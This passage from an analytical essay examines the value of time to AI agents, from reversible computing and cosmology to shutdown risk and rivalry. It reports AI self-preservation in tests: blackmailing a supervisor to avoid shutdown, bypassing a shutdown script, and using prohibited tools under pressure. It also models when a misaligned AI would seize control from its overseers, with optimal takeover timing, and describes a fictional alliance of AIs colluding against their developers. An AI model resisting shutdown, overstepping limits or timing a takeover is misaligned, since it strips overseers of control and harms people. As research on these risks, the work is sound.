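where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the absolute temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. A reversible computer avoids most of this by keeping enough information to run each step backwards. It can copy out its answer, then retrace its steps to clear its memory without erasing anything.

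Reversible steps still waste some energy, and they waste more at higher speeds. *Gigahertz Sub-Landauer Momentum Computing* (2022) describes a family of superconducting circuits in which the energy lost per step is inversely proportional to the time the step takes. It also proposes a faster design that uses the momentum of its components and tries to recover the energy at the end of each step. To waste a tenth as much energy per step, a machine built from the slower circuits must take at least ten times as long over each step. *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (2017) points out that it then needs ten times as many devices to do the same amount of work per second. An agent with enough matter to build those devices could therefore save energy without losing throughput, but a single chain of thought would still take ten times as long.

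Even a perfectly patient agent shouldn't run as slowly as possible, because circuits leak energy over time and accumulate errors that the machine has to correct. Suppose a step that takes t nanoseconds wastes 100/t units of energy through friction and t units through leakage. The total is 101 units at one nanosecond, 20 at ten, and 101 again at a hundred. The patient agent would choose ten nanoseconds and do about five times as much computation per unit of energy as it would at one. To do better, it would need circuits that leak less. *Quantum Foundations of Classical Reversible Computing* (2021) calculates that, in circuits of this type, increasing the maximum efficiency by a factor of N also makes the optimal step time N times as long.

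### Waiting for a colder universe

Landauer's formula also suggests that an agent should wait before it computes. The coldest place to send waste heat without spending energy on refrigeration is usually the background radiation left over from the Big Bang, which is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as the universe expands. Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017), in *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, calculate that its temperature will level off in about 1.4 trillion years, at around 10^−30 degrees. Erasing a bit will then take about 10^30 times less energy than it does now. On these figures, the mass of the Earth, converted to energy, could power more computing in that era than the observable universe could today.

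They suggest that we see no aliens because advanced civilizations may have collected their resources and gone dormant until the universe is colder. This is called the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the biological term for sleeping through a hot season. The levelling off matters because if the universe kept getting colder, waiting a little longer would always be better, and a civilization might never use its energy.

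The full gain is probably out of reach. Below about 10^−8 degrees, errors come mainly from quantum effects, which further cooling doesn't reduce. The background will reach that temperature in about 270 billion years, when a unit of energy will erase roughly 270 million times as many bits as now. Ord adds that hardware may not work reliably near these temperatures. Cooling is also slow. At 10^−30 degrees, even a civilization the size of a supercluster would need about 10^17 years to radiate away the heat from one erased bit.

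Sandberg and colleagues also show what time is worth to a civilization that has a very distant deadline. A machine of fixed size that gives off heat at a rate P warms itself to a temperature proportional to P^(1/4), as long as that is well above the background. If it spreads energy E evenly over t years, then P = E/t, and the number of bits it can erase, N, satisfies

N ∝ E/T ∝ E^(3/4) × t^(1/4)

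One percent more energy therefore allows about 0.75% more computing, and one percent more time allows about 0.25% more. By this measure, the marginal value of time is positive but tiny. If the deadline is 10^34 years away, one percent more time is 10^32 years, so one extra year is worth almost nothing.

Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that there is no need to wait, because the heat doesn't have to go into the background radiation. To erase a random bit, a machine has to move the bit's disorder, or entropy, somewhere else, and today's universe has plenty of places to put it. For example, an engine running on the heat that flows from a hot block to a cold one can power the erasing and push the entropy into the cold block, until both blocks are at the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase depends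 on how far apart the two temperatures were at the start, not on the temperature of the background radiation, so the machine gains nothing by waiting.

A civilization would begin to benefit from waiting only after it controlled all the matter it could reach and had used up every such difference. It could then exploit only the contrast between its own matter and the background, which grows as the background cools. Bennett and colleagues accept the original argument for that late stage.

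Their objection looks right to me, but it doesn't make time scarce. One unit of stored order erases one bit whether the agent uses it now or in a trillion years. Both papers expect a civilization to take control of resources early, because uncontrolled stars and gas keep wasting them. So a secure, patient agent has a slight reason to collect resources quickly, but hardly any reason to use them quickly.

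### If dark energy changes

All these estimates assume that dark energy, whatever is speeding up the universe's expansion, stays constant. In 2025 researchers on DESI, a survey that maps millions of galaxies, found signs that dark energy is weakening. In Schilling's *Dark energy could be fading* (2026), the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans says she is "very convinced" by the result, while the cosmologist George Efstathiou is even more confident that the team has misinterpreted it. Space Daily's *In March 2025, DESI used nearly 15 million galaxies and quasars* (2026) reports that a more precise measurement in July 2026 moved part of the evidence back towards constant dark energy.

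If dark energy fades enough for the expansion to stop speeding up, there may be no limit to how many galaxies an agent can eventually reach, and it would lose even less by delaying. But dark energy could also turn into a force that pulls the universe together. In *The Lifespan of our Universe*, Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025) fitted one such model to the data and found that the universe would stop expanding in about 11 billion years and collapse in about 20 billion. The data leave the model's parameters very uncertain. If the forecast were correct, even the patient agent would have a deadline, long before the universe was cold enough for aestivation to be worthwhile. A million-year delay would still use up only 0.005% of the agent's time.

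### Goals that make a secure agent hurry

A perfectly safe agent can still be impatient because of what it wants. The simplest case is an agent that discounts future rewards. Suppose such an agent expects a result worth $1 billion to it and has to wait one more year. The table compares annual discount factors of 0.99 and 0.999999.

| | 0.99 | 0.999999 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss from a one-year delay | $10 million | $1,000 |
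| If success is 90% likely now, how likely it must be after a year for waiting to be worthwhile | 90.91% | 90.00009% |
| Time for a future reward to lose half its present value | 69 years | 693,000 years |

The first agent would pay up to $10 million for a faster laboratory that saved a year. The second would pay at most $1,000, so it would nearly always accept the delay. But the second agent still loses a millionth of the value by waiting a year, which is 5,000 times the share of galaxies that expansion puts out of reach each year. It would never wait 1.4 trillion years for a colder universe. Even with the full 10^30-fold gain, that wait would be worthwhile only to an agent that discounted the future by less than about one part in 20 billion a year.

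The effect of a delay also depends on whether the agent discounts by calendar time or subjective time. If an agent running at fifty times human speed applies a factor of 0.99 to each subjective year, a calendar year's delay multiplies the reward by 0.99^50, or about 0.6, so the $1 billion result loses nearly $400 million. But if the agent has nothing else to do, it can easily avoid most of this loss. As Sandberg and colleagues observe, it could slow down or switch itself off until the result is ready, and then hardly any subjective time would pass.

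A deadline also makes time valuable, but only until it passes. Many tasks that people give AI agents have deadlines, even if nobody writes them down, because somebody is waiting for the result.

Human lifespans create deadlines too. Bostrom contrasts people who care about the total number of happy lives with those who care mainly about people who exist now or will exist anyway. The second group has to weigh the risk of a catastrophe against the certainty that people will die of old age while they wait for better medicine. About 60 million of the world's eight billion people die each year, or roughly 0.75%. If a technology would save everyone alive when it arrives, and a catastrophe would kill them all, a year's delay is worthwhile for the second group only if it lowers the risk by at least about 0.75 percentage points. A reduction of one part in a billion would be enough for the first group,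 on Bostrom's figures.

Some goals earn a reward every day. If an agent earns a point for each day that a museum is open and the building will last 10,000 days, opening a day late permanently loses one point. If the building lasts forever, the total is infinite whichever day it opens. An agent that compares running totals will still prefer to open today, because its total will always be one point higher than if it opened tomorrow. An agent that cares only about the long-run average will be indifferent.

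Omohundro's related reason for haste is that an agent that adopts a more efficient design sooner benefits from it for longer. This is true of an agent that has to keep working, but the patient theorem-prover could stop work until the better design was ready and save its energy for then.

Finally, an agent may want something that decays. Tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen, loses about 5.5% of its atoms each year, so an agent storing it for later use has the same reason to hurry as one with an annual discount factor of 0.945. An agent that wants to record a language with three elderly speakers has a much stronger reason, because whatever is still unrecorded when the last speaker dies can't be recovered with any amount of energy or computing power.

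## When does the threat of shutdown make time valuable?

An agent that nobody can switch off loses almost nothing by waiting for a power line to be built or for the universe to cool. But operators of today's AI agents can stop a run at any moment, retrain the underlying model or replace it with a newer one. If an agent has to be running to reach its goal, any of these could stop it from succeeding, and the longer the goal takes, the more likely one of them is to happen first.

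### Shutdown risk works like impatience

Suppose an agent earns a reward r at every step and discounts the future by γ, and after each step there is a chance p that its operator shuts it down for good. To earn the reward due in t steps, it has to survive t times, which has a probability of (1 − p)ᵗ. Its expected total is

r + γ(1 − p)r + γ²(1 − p)²r + … = r / (1 − γ(1 − p))

The chance of survival multiplies γ at every step, so the risk has the same effect as a lower discount factor. With γ = 0.99 and a 1% chance of shutdown per step (p = 0.01), the product is 0.9801 and the total is about 50r, half of the 100r it would be without the risk. A future reward loses half its present value in about 34 steps instead of 69.

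For a project that produces value only at the end, a yearly hazard rate of shutdown, h, is easier to use. The chance that the agent is still running after T years is e^(−hT), so a short delay reduces the project's expected value by a fraction of about h times the delay. At h = 0.5, a one-month delay reduces it by about 4%. The risk of shutdown therefore makes d positive in the formula m × d, even for an agent that would otherwise have no reason to hurry.

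The risk of shutdown accumulates with wall-clock time, so an agent can't avoid it by switching itself off while it waits. Its operator could still delete it in the meantime.

The risk of shutdown matters only for results that depend on the agent still running. If the agent has ordered a data centre and people will finish building it regardless, shutting the agent down the next day doesn't stop the work.

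### Paying to remove the risk

Unlike ordinary impatience, a threat of shutdown is something an agent might be able to remove. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, calculates when a self-interested agent would do so. At any step, the agent in this model can "confront" its overseers by seizing control so that nobody can ever shut it down. It takes a one-time penalty C, gives up that step's reward and then receives r at every later step.

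With γ = 0.99, safety is worth 99r from the next step on. Cooperating under a 1% risk is worth 50.25r. The agent therefore confronts its overseers if C is less than the difference, 48.75r, or about 49 steps' worth of reward. The table gives this limit for other values, with everything in units of r.

| Discount factor | Chance of shutdown per step | Value of cooperating | Value of safety from the next step | Highest cost worth paying |
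|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1% | 50.25 | 99 | 48.75 |
| 0.99 | 0.1% | 90.99 | 99 | 8.01 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 5.26 | 9 | 3.74 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 1.33 | 1 | None |

The agent in the last row cares so little about the future that it wouldn't give up one step's reward to remove a 50% risk. Saklakov also says that almost any misaligned agent, meaning one whose reward includes no penalty for harming or disempowering people, would want to take control. The formulas support this only for patient agents. Even if confrontation has no cost, γ must be greater than 1/(1 + √p), which is about 0.91 when p is 0.01.

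Time is valuable to a patient agent in this model. If C is zero, confronting now is worth 99r, and confronting one step later is worth r + 0.9801 × 99r, or 98.03r. By waiting, the agent loses nearly a full step's reward and gains nothing, so it either confronts immediately or never does.

Saklakov adds that people who expect a confrontation will try to shut the agent down first. That raises p, which makes confrontation more attractive. Peace is stable in the model only if the agent would lose by fighting.

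All this assumes that confrontation always succeeds. Suppose instead that it succeeds with probability q and the agent gets nothing if it fails. At a 1% risk of shutdown, confrontation is worthwhile only if 99q is more than 50.25, even if the attempt has no other downside, so the agent needs at least a 51% chance of success. At a 0.1% risk, it needs a 92% chance. An agent under a mild threat therefore has little reason to risk confrontation, however patient it is.

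### When waiting improves the odds

The model also assumes that conditions never change. Saklakov concedes in a footnote that the analysis would be more complex if waiting could make success more likely or cheaper. Suppose the chance of success, q(t), grows as the agent gathers resources. The chance that the agent survives until time t and then succeeds is

e^(−ht) × q(t)

This is highest when q′(t)/q(t) = h. The agent should wait while the proportional growth rate of its chance of success is above the hazard rate, and act when the two are equal. If h is 10% a year and the chance of success is growing by 20% a year, waiting is worthwhile.

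For a simple example, let q(t) = 1 − e^(−kt), where k measures how quickly the agent's prospects improve. The best time to act is then

t = ln(1 + k/h) / k

| Hazard rate per year | Best time to act | Chance of lasting until then | Chance of success at that point | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7.9 years | 92% | 98% | 91% |
| 0.1 | 3.6 years | 70% | 83% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 1.4 years | 50% | 50% | 25% |
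| 1 | 0.8 years | 44% | 33% | 15% |

The table uses k = 0.5 a year as an illustration. Nobody has measured k for such an agent, and real prospects need not improve along this curve. The table shows how a greater threat could lead an agent to act sooner and at worse odds. The rule covers when to act but not whether to, and an agent with a 15% chance of success may do better to keep cooperating.

The same rule applies to harmless plans, such as choosing when to launch a product before the money runs out.

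An agent that thinks at fifty times human speed gets forty subjective years of thinking done in the 0.8 years before the best moment. If thinking is all that improves its chances, k might be fifty times as high, and with h = 1 the best moment would come after about seven weeks. But suppose the plan can't work until someone has built a data centre, which takes two years, and the agent's chances improve along the original curve only after that. The best moment then comes two years later than it did originally, and forty subjective years of planning can't bring it forward.

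In this second illustration, the overall chance falls from 15% to 2% at h = 1, but only from 58% to 48% at h = 0.1. Finishing the building a month early would multiply the overall chance by 1.09 at h = 1 and by 1.01 at h = 0.1. A quicker builder would therefore be worth far more to an agent under a severe threat than to one under a mild threat.

### Act early or wait for decades?

*Can the AI afford to wait?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that waiting may be very risky for an AI with a goal its developers wouldn't approve of. Further training might change the goal, even by accident, or the developers might abandon the model for a better one. The AI would have to weigh this "goal decay" against its improving chances of success, as in the waiting rule, with a change of goal counted as part of h. The first takeover attempt might therefore come from a fairly weak AI, which people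 would have a better chance of defeating.

The AI's reason to hurry depends largely on whether it could protect its goal during training. If it learned to do that before it was strong enough to take over, training would give it no reason to hurry. It would also lose less by waiting if training changed the goal only slightly. The post's author guesses that cancelled projects and failed companies are a smaller risk to the AI than training, but that the AI can do less about them, so the hazard rate could never fall to zero.

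One commenter doubts that the first AIs able to attempt a takeover would be good at deciding whether to wait. Some might act too early and others too late. If so, an early attempt wouldn't show that the AI had been right to hurry.

By contrast, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues in *A rogue superintelligence could wait decades before striking* that a highly advanced, hostile AI might spend years or decades gathering resources, winning trust and making people depend on it for infrastructure and important decisions. By the time it acted, he argues, people could hardly resist. In the waiting rule, q would keep growing, and h would presumably fall as people became less able to do without the AI.

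Yampolskiy suggests that such an AI could be "functionally immortal", and the argument depends heavily on this. At a hazard rate of 0.1 a year, an agent has only a 14% chance of lasting twenty years, compared with 82% at a rate of 0.01. Even an AI that doesn't mind waiting can't count on waiting for decades if its developers replace their models every couple of years. The disagreement with the forum post is therefore mostly about the AI's hazard rate, and the two describe AIs of very different strength.

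In *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) describes what else such an AI would have to weigh when choosing between its best plan for taking over and its "best benign alternative". The choice depends on how much it values that alternative, how much it values the world after a successful takeover, how strongly it objects to the actions a takeover requires, how likely it is to succeed and how bad failure would be.

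A threat of shutdown mainly makes cooperating less valuable to an AI. Suppose a successful takeover is worth 100 to the AI, a failed one is worth −100 and cooperating is worth 50. The AI then needs a 75% chance of success to attempt a takeover. If it expects to be shut down soon, cooperating might be worth only 10, and a 55% chance would be enough. If it also strongly objects to lying or harming people, it may not attempt a takeover whatever the odds.

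Carlsmith adds that the AI's goal has to extend far enough into the future for power to be useful. An agent that has five minutes to fetch coffee gains nothing from a takeover that takes longer. He notes that classic arguments about AI risk usually assume an AI so powerful that it can take over easily and in many ways, so the choice involves few tradeoffs. For weaker AIs, whether takeover is worth attempting depends on the details of their goals.

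A reply to the forum post argues that an AI weaker than the rest of the world combined has better options than a takeover. It could trade with people, ask for legal rights or try to persuade others to share its goals. Its writings could keep persuading people after its deletion, so an AI that relied on them would lose less through shutdown and have less reason to hurry. In a comment on Carlsmith's essay, Matthew Barnett argues that seizing power unlawfully or destructively has drawbacks of its own. However, a deal that people must fulfil after the AI's shutdown is valuable to the AI only if it trusts them to do so.

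### How long models stay in service

Published retirement dates give a rough estimate of a model's hazard rate. Anthropic retired Claude 2 after about 24 months, Claude 2.1 after about 20 and the first version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet after about 16. If retirement came at random, the average of 20 months would imply a hazard rate of 0.6 a year, and an agent with k = 0.5 would do best to act after 1.2 years. This is a small sample from one company, and all three models are old by the standards of 2026.

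Anthropic, however, gives customers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a public model, so retirement works as a deadline rather than a random event. An agent that can still finish by the deadline loses nothing by waiting, whereas under a constant hazard rate every month of delay lowers its chance of finishing.

Most agents also stop long before anyone retires their model. A coding agent's run often ends within minutes or hours because the work is done, while other copies of the model keep running. Ending one run is a small loss to an agent that only wants the work finished and knows another copy can take over. Retiring the model might also be a small loss if its successor has similar goals. The hazard rate therefore depends on what has to survive for the agent to achieve its goal, which could be one run, one model or just an aim that many models share.

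In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it had released publicly for at least as long as the company exists, partly because some models had tried to avoid shutdown in tests. A preserved model can run again, so shutting it down may only pause it. If the agent expects to be restored with probability s, and loses nothing in the meantime, its effective hazard rate is (1 − s)h. With h = 1 and s = 0.9, the effective rate is 0.1, and the best time to act in the earlier table moves from 0.8 years to 3.6.

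The real effect is probably smaller, because storing the weights doesn't commit anyone to running them. A restored agent may also return without its accounts, unfinished work or influence, or after a deadline has passed. And if developers retrain a model, a stored copy keeps the old goal, but people use the new version.

### What models do when someone tries to stop them

In 2025 Anthropic put AI models in charge of a fictional company's email. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) describes how Claude 4 could work out from the messages that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and was having an affair. It threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown. Claude Opus 4 used blackmail in up to 96% of runs. Models from every major developer that Anthropic tested were at least sometimes willing to do something harmful in similar scenarios.

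Anthropic knew of no such case in real use, according to the extracts from its report in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (2026). It also noted that the blackmail scenario let models try to stop an imminent threat, and that models might also act against more distant ones. The experiment set a fixed deadline of 5 p.m. for the shutdown, so it can't show how a model would respond to a hazard rate, such as a small chance of shutdown every month.

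No Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in this test. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why* reports that training on similar scenarios brought Claude Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate close to zero, but that the model still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5 and later models in very different situations. Training on examples much less like the test worked equally well with about 1/28 of the data, and Anthropic expects that improvement to carry over to more situations.

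*Narration-of-Thought* (2026) reports 48 new runs of Anthropic's blackmail and corporate-espionage scenarios, in which models either refused or ran out of space while refusing. It concludes that a real test would need harder and less public scenarios. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, found other failures in leading models, including sabotaged code and help with fraud.

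Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research tested something closer to an ordinary interruption. Thorstad reports that they gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told each one partway through that requesting the next problem would run a script that shut it down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 bypassed the script and continued with the problems in 88% to 95% of runs.

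When the researchers told the models to allow the shutdown, the rate of resistance fell to 2% for o3 and zero for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate also fell to 2% when they added that the shutdown took priority over every other instruction. This suggests that most of the resistance came from conflicting instructions, because the models had a job to finish and nobody had made clear that stopping was more important.

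A Google DeepMind team found further evidence for this explanation. According to Thorstad, resistance disappeared in three leading models when the team either explained how to carry out the shutdown or told them that a more capable system would replace them. If the models had been trying to survive, news of their replacement should have made them resist more. Thorstad adds that the task involved no significant harm, so it provides little evidence about what a model would do in a catastrophe.

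*PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi et al., 2025) tested twelve models under six kinds of pressure, including deadlines, threats of replacement, financial losses and scarce resources. Each model had a task and two tools for completing it, one safe and one dangerous. The instructions prohibited the dangerous tool and explained the harm it would do. The safe tool always returned an error, and up to twelve messages then raised the pressure step by step. In the deadline version, the time left fell from more than six months to less than an hour.

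On average, the models used the dangerous tool in 18.6% of scenarios without pressure and 46.9% with it. The rate rose from 2.2% to 10.5% for OpenAI's o3 and from 3.7% to 77.8% for Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash. The models could identify the tool as off limits, and did so more than 99% of the time when the researchers asked them directly.

All six kinds of pressure raised the rate, so the effect isn't specific to time or survival. A model under pressure also gets up to twelve more rounds in which to give in, and it can't finish the task safely in any of them. Some of the increase may come from these extra chances rather than from the content of the messages.

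The largest recent test found much less resistance. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted requests to stop into recordings of agents working on software. They tested seven models 63,000 times, using six requests at various points in the work. The models could check a digital signature to confirm that a request came from their operator.

The models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on one set of programming tasks, 3.6% on a set of command-line tasks and 1.4% on recordings of real developers' sessions. The highest rate for any model was 11.7%, for Qwen 3.8 27B on the command-line tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Fable 5 never exceeded 0.3%.

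The models complied much less often when they couldn't check who had sent the request. Qwen's noncompliance rate on the command-line tasks rose to 47.5%, and Fable 5's rose from zero to 23%. Ignoring such a request can be sensible, because an attacker could have planted it. Gemini 3.1 Pro usually obeyed real requests, but it also stopped for 26 of the 32 fake ones that Biyani and colleagues hid in files.

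Some of the models' stated reasons did concern time. On the programming tasks, models wrote that the work was nearly finished in 14.4% of the non-compliant responses, and put the task first in 12%. When a request to stop included a warning that the token budget was almost used up, Kimi K3 treated it as a deadline and wrote, "I need to quickly apply the fix before running out of budget". Only about 15 of the 63,000 responses were like this.

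An agent should value time most when it is about to finish, because a few more seconds can then turn hours of work into a usable result. Non-compliance fit this pattern on the programming tasks, rising from 0.3% early in the recordings to 1.2% late in them. But on the command-line tasks it peaked at 4.5% around the middle and fell to 1.9% at the end, partly because fewer responses called the request suspicious.

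These tests cover only goals that people gave the models, and only what a model does after it receives a shutdown request. An agent that had persuaded its operator never to send one would pass. Biyani and colleagues also warn that the reason a model gives for its behavior may not be the real one.

Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of models available up to mid-2025 in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. They rated the evidence for self-preservation "weakly plausible", a judgement about the quality of the evidence, not the likelihood of the behaviour. Their main concern was that models' behaviour in artificial tests may not predict what they do in real use.

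An experiment on the value of time would have to vary the chance of shutdown per hour. Researchers could tell an agent that there is a 10% or a 30% chance of shutdown in the next hour, and let it choose between handing in a rough result now and one worth 20% more in an hour. An agent that takes the risk into account should wait at 10%, because the better result has an expected value 8% higher than the rough one. At 30%, it should hand in the rough result at once, because the better result's expected value is 16% lower.

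## How do rival agents change the value of time?

A rival can make time scarce even for a patient agent, because the agent needs to finish first. Suppose two agents want the same mountaintop for a telescope, and the planning office gives it to whichever files a complete application first. Nobody threatens to shut either agent down, and neither minds whether its telescope opens this year or in a thousand years. If a storm delays both by a week, neither loses anything, but if it delays only one, that agent may lose the mountaintop for good.

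An hour matters most when the race between two agents is close. Suppose their finishing dates are independent, each with a standard deviation of ten days.

| Expected lead over the rival | Chance of finishing first | Gain from saving one more day |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 2.8 percentage points |
| 10 days | 76% | 2.1 points |
| 30 days | 98% | 0.3 points |
| 60 days | Over 99.99% | Almost nothing |

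If the site is worth $100 million to each agent, two tied agents would each pay up to $2.8 million to save a day. If both pay the full amount, each agent's chance of getting the site returns to 50%, and together they have spent $5.6 million with no gain to either.

Rivals also make time more valuable on a much larger scale. A secure agent with the universe to itself loses almost nothing by waiting a year, but if a rival is heading for the same galaxies, starting late could mean losing most of them.

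### What a month's lead is worth

One way to measure a lead between AI developers is to compare their models' *time horizons*. METR defines a model's time horizon as the length of task it can complete about half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to *METR Time Horizons*, the horizon used to double every seven months, but doubled about every 3.5 months for more recent models. The table shows how large a one-month lead is at these two rates and at two faster ones.

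| Pace of progress | Doubling time | Leader's horizon divided by follower's |
|---|---|---|
| Older trend | 7 months | 1.10 |
| Recent trend | 3.5 months | 1.22 |
| Twice the recent trend | 1.75 months | 1.49 |
| Ten times the recent trend | 11 days | 7.2 |

On the recent trend, when the leader's model can manage eight-hour tasks, the model of a follower one month behind can manage tasks of about six and a half hours. If both progress ten times faster, the follower's model can manage tasks of only 66 minutes, because the one-month lead then contains ten months of progress at the old pace.

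Tenfold acceleration is an assumption, but progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures it examined. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled, and at that rate a month's lead equals about two months of progress at the earlier pace.

The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at one month. The lead stays constant if each developer's speed depends only on how advanced its own AI is, because the follower then reaches every stage a month after the leader. But if the follower is behind by a fixed amount of work, tenfold acceleration shrinks a month's lead to three days, and the ratio stays at 1.22. The follower can also catch up by copying the leader's methods or stealing its model.

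Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues found, in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, that under some conditions a firm with an arbitrarily small head start can keep its rivals out of a patent race, because they have no hope of winning and so no reason to spend money trying. An hour is then worth little to either side. If the follower can leapfrog the leader, for example through a lucky discovery, both have a reason to keep hurrying.

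### Moving early for fear of being second

Competition can also make both sides act sooner than either would like. *Preemption and Rent Equalization in the Adoption of New Technology* (Fudenberg and Tirole, 1985) studies two firms, each deciding when to adopt a new technology.

Suppose two agents can each send a mining probe to an asteroid, and the available engines improve every month. Launching first in month t is worth 10t − t²/2, which peaks at 50 in month 10. Launching second is always worth 18, and launching simultaneously is worth less than 18. An agent without a rival would wait until month 10. But if it expects a rival to launch then, it can get almost 50 instead of 18 by launching slightly earlier. The rival can work this out too, so it plans to launch earlier still. The planned launch keeps getting earlier until month 2, when launching first is also worth 18 and neither agent gains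 by going sooner.

Each agent ends up with 18. If they tossed a coin and let the winner launch first in month 10, each could expect 34. They can't do this if the loser is free to launch in month 9.

Steg (2016) sets out the conditions for this result in *On Preemption in Discrete and Continuous Time*. Adoption is irreversible and gets cheaper over time, and the first firm to adopt gains more than the second. Each firm can see what the other has done and respond, instead of fixing its date in advance. Fudenberg and Tirole found that the first and second firms end up equally well off when there are only two, but that this need not hold for larger groups.

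They also found an exception in which both sides can wait. Suppose launching together in month 15 is worth 55 to each agent. Neither can get more than 50 by going alone, so each will wait as long as it expects the other to. However, this depends on quick reactions. Steg shows that if the firms can act only at fixed intervals, the only symmetric equilibrium approaches the early rush as the intervals get shorter. A firm that moves one interval early has the technology to itself until the other can respond, and that small gain is enough to stop them from waiting. They can still wait if both are willing to forgo a very small gain.

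### When one side is losing ground

Rivals may also fight over what they want. *Rationalist explanations for war* (Fearon, 1995) shows that there is nearly always a deal both sides would prefer, because fighting destroys things they could have shared. It gives two main reasons why rational states might fight anyway. They may have secret information about their strength or resolve and a reason to misrepresent it, or they may be unable to trust each other to keep a deal.

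Fearon illustrates the second problem with two gunslingers. Each would rather live in peace than have a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Without a sheriff, neither can credibly promise not to do this. Repeated dealings don't help, because the victim would be dead and unable to punish the broken promise.

Suppose two agents are dividing a prize. Each has a 60% chance of winning all of it by attacking first and a 40% chance if the other attacks first, and each loses the equivalent of 5% of the prize by fighting. Each then needs at least 55% of the prize to leave the other alone, so no split satisfies both. If each lost 15% by fighting, each would need only 45%, and an equal split would be stable. Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often rule out every deal, and thinks they more often leave less room for agreement. Even in July 1914, when European leaders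 had extreme views about the benefits of attacking first, they didn't reason that those benefits ruled out every deal.

A declining agent has another reason to act now. Suppose two agents share an output of 1 unit a year. The declining agent has a 60% chance of winning a war today, but only a 20% chance from next year. A war permanently destroys 10% of the output, and the winner takes the rest. From next year, the rising agent can therefore insist on at least 72% of the output (an 80% chance of winning the remaining 90%), which leaves the declining agent with at most 28%. The table compares the declining agent's two options, assuming that peace gives it all of the first year's output.

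| Annual discount factor | Value of fighting now | Most it can get from peace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.08 | 1.28 |
| 0.9 | 5.40 | 3.52 |
| 0.99 | 54.00 | 28.72 |

Patient declining agents fight where an impatient one keeps the peace, because they care more about the later years in which they will be weak. Patience makes time almost worthless to an agent that is alone and safe, but it makes a declining one hurry. At a discount factor of 0.9, both sides would do better if they agreed to give the declining agent 57% forever, but the rising agent can't bind itself to keep giving up that share after its position improves. Fearon says the declining side acts because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, rather than an attack.

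*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that large, rapid shifts in power explain both preventive and preemptive war. An agent that does not strike first also shifts power, because it gives the other side the chance to strike. Slower shifts are easier to manage. If the declining agent's chance of winning fell from 60% to 20% over ten years instead of one, and the discount factor was 0.9, the rising agent could keep the peace by giving it about 86% of the first year's output and a smaller share each year after that.

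*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* applies this reasoning to countries racing to build superintelligence. It argues that the risk of war is significant shortly before one of them succeeds, mainly because the leading country can't credibly promise how it will use its power afterwards.

### Many AIs with different goals

According to a related argument, AIs seeking power would have to act early because developers keep releasing new ones. Each new AI might have a different goal from the last, and even an updated version of the same model could be a rival if the update changed its goal.

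Suppose an AI has a chance P of defeating humanity and must then fight every other AI for control. If there are N equally strong AIs, including itself, its overall chance of winning control is P/N. It should wait as long as P is growing by a larger percentage than N. This resembles the waiting rule for an agent under threat of shutdown, with the percentage growth rate of N in place of the hazard rate.

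Rivals can make a quick, risky plan better than a slow, reliable one. If P starts at 1% and doubles every year, it reaches 100% after 6.6 years. If N, the number of AIs, starts at 1 and grows by 50% a year, there are about 15 AIs by then, and the overall chance, P/N, is 6.8%. A faster plan that raises P to 50% in three years but no higher gives an overall chance of 14.8%.

If N triples every year instead, waiting one year cuts the overall chance from 1% to 0.67%, so the AI does best by acting immediately. The same holds if its initial chance is one in a million. On this argument, the AIs that improve most slowly have the most reason to act soon, and people would see many failed attempts before a dangerous one.

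Like the waiting rule, this argument covers when to attack but not whether to, and an AI with a 1% chance of winning may do better to cooperate with people. The argument also assumes that the losers get nothing. If AIs can divide what they win, a new AI reduces each share but doesn't threaten to leave the others with nothing. As an AI gets close to winning, the others also have a reason to join people in stopping it, which makes being ahead less attractive.

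### A fictional alliance

AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) is a scenario from the group behind *AI 2027*. The leading American company's AI, Agent-4, secretly has goals its developers would reject, and two American competitors are only a month behind. Expecting to be shut down, Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal a copy of it. The copy then makes a deal with China's leading AI, Deep-1, which also has its own goals. Neither can defeat the United States alone, and each would betray the other if it could win without it. They therefore combine hundreds of thousands of copies of both into one organisation, so that each continues to need the other.

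The allies later put their chance of taking over the world at only 10%. They could gather more resources by waiting, but the United States has more computing power, and its AI, Elara-3, would soon overtake them. They are in the position of Powell's declining side, so they try to start a war at once. When the United States responds with restraint, they offer Elara-3 a deal instead. The allies leave Earth alone and get three-quarters of the rest of the universe.

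These terms are surprisingly good by Fearon's reasoning. A side with a 10% chance of winning should get about 10%, plus whatever the other side would give up to avoid a war. So Elara-3 must value avoiding the war and its risks as much as 65% of the universe. The scenario explains this by making Elara-3 averse to risk and human deaths, but a less cautious opponent might offer much less.

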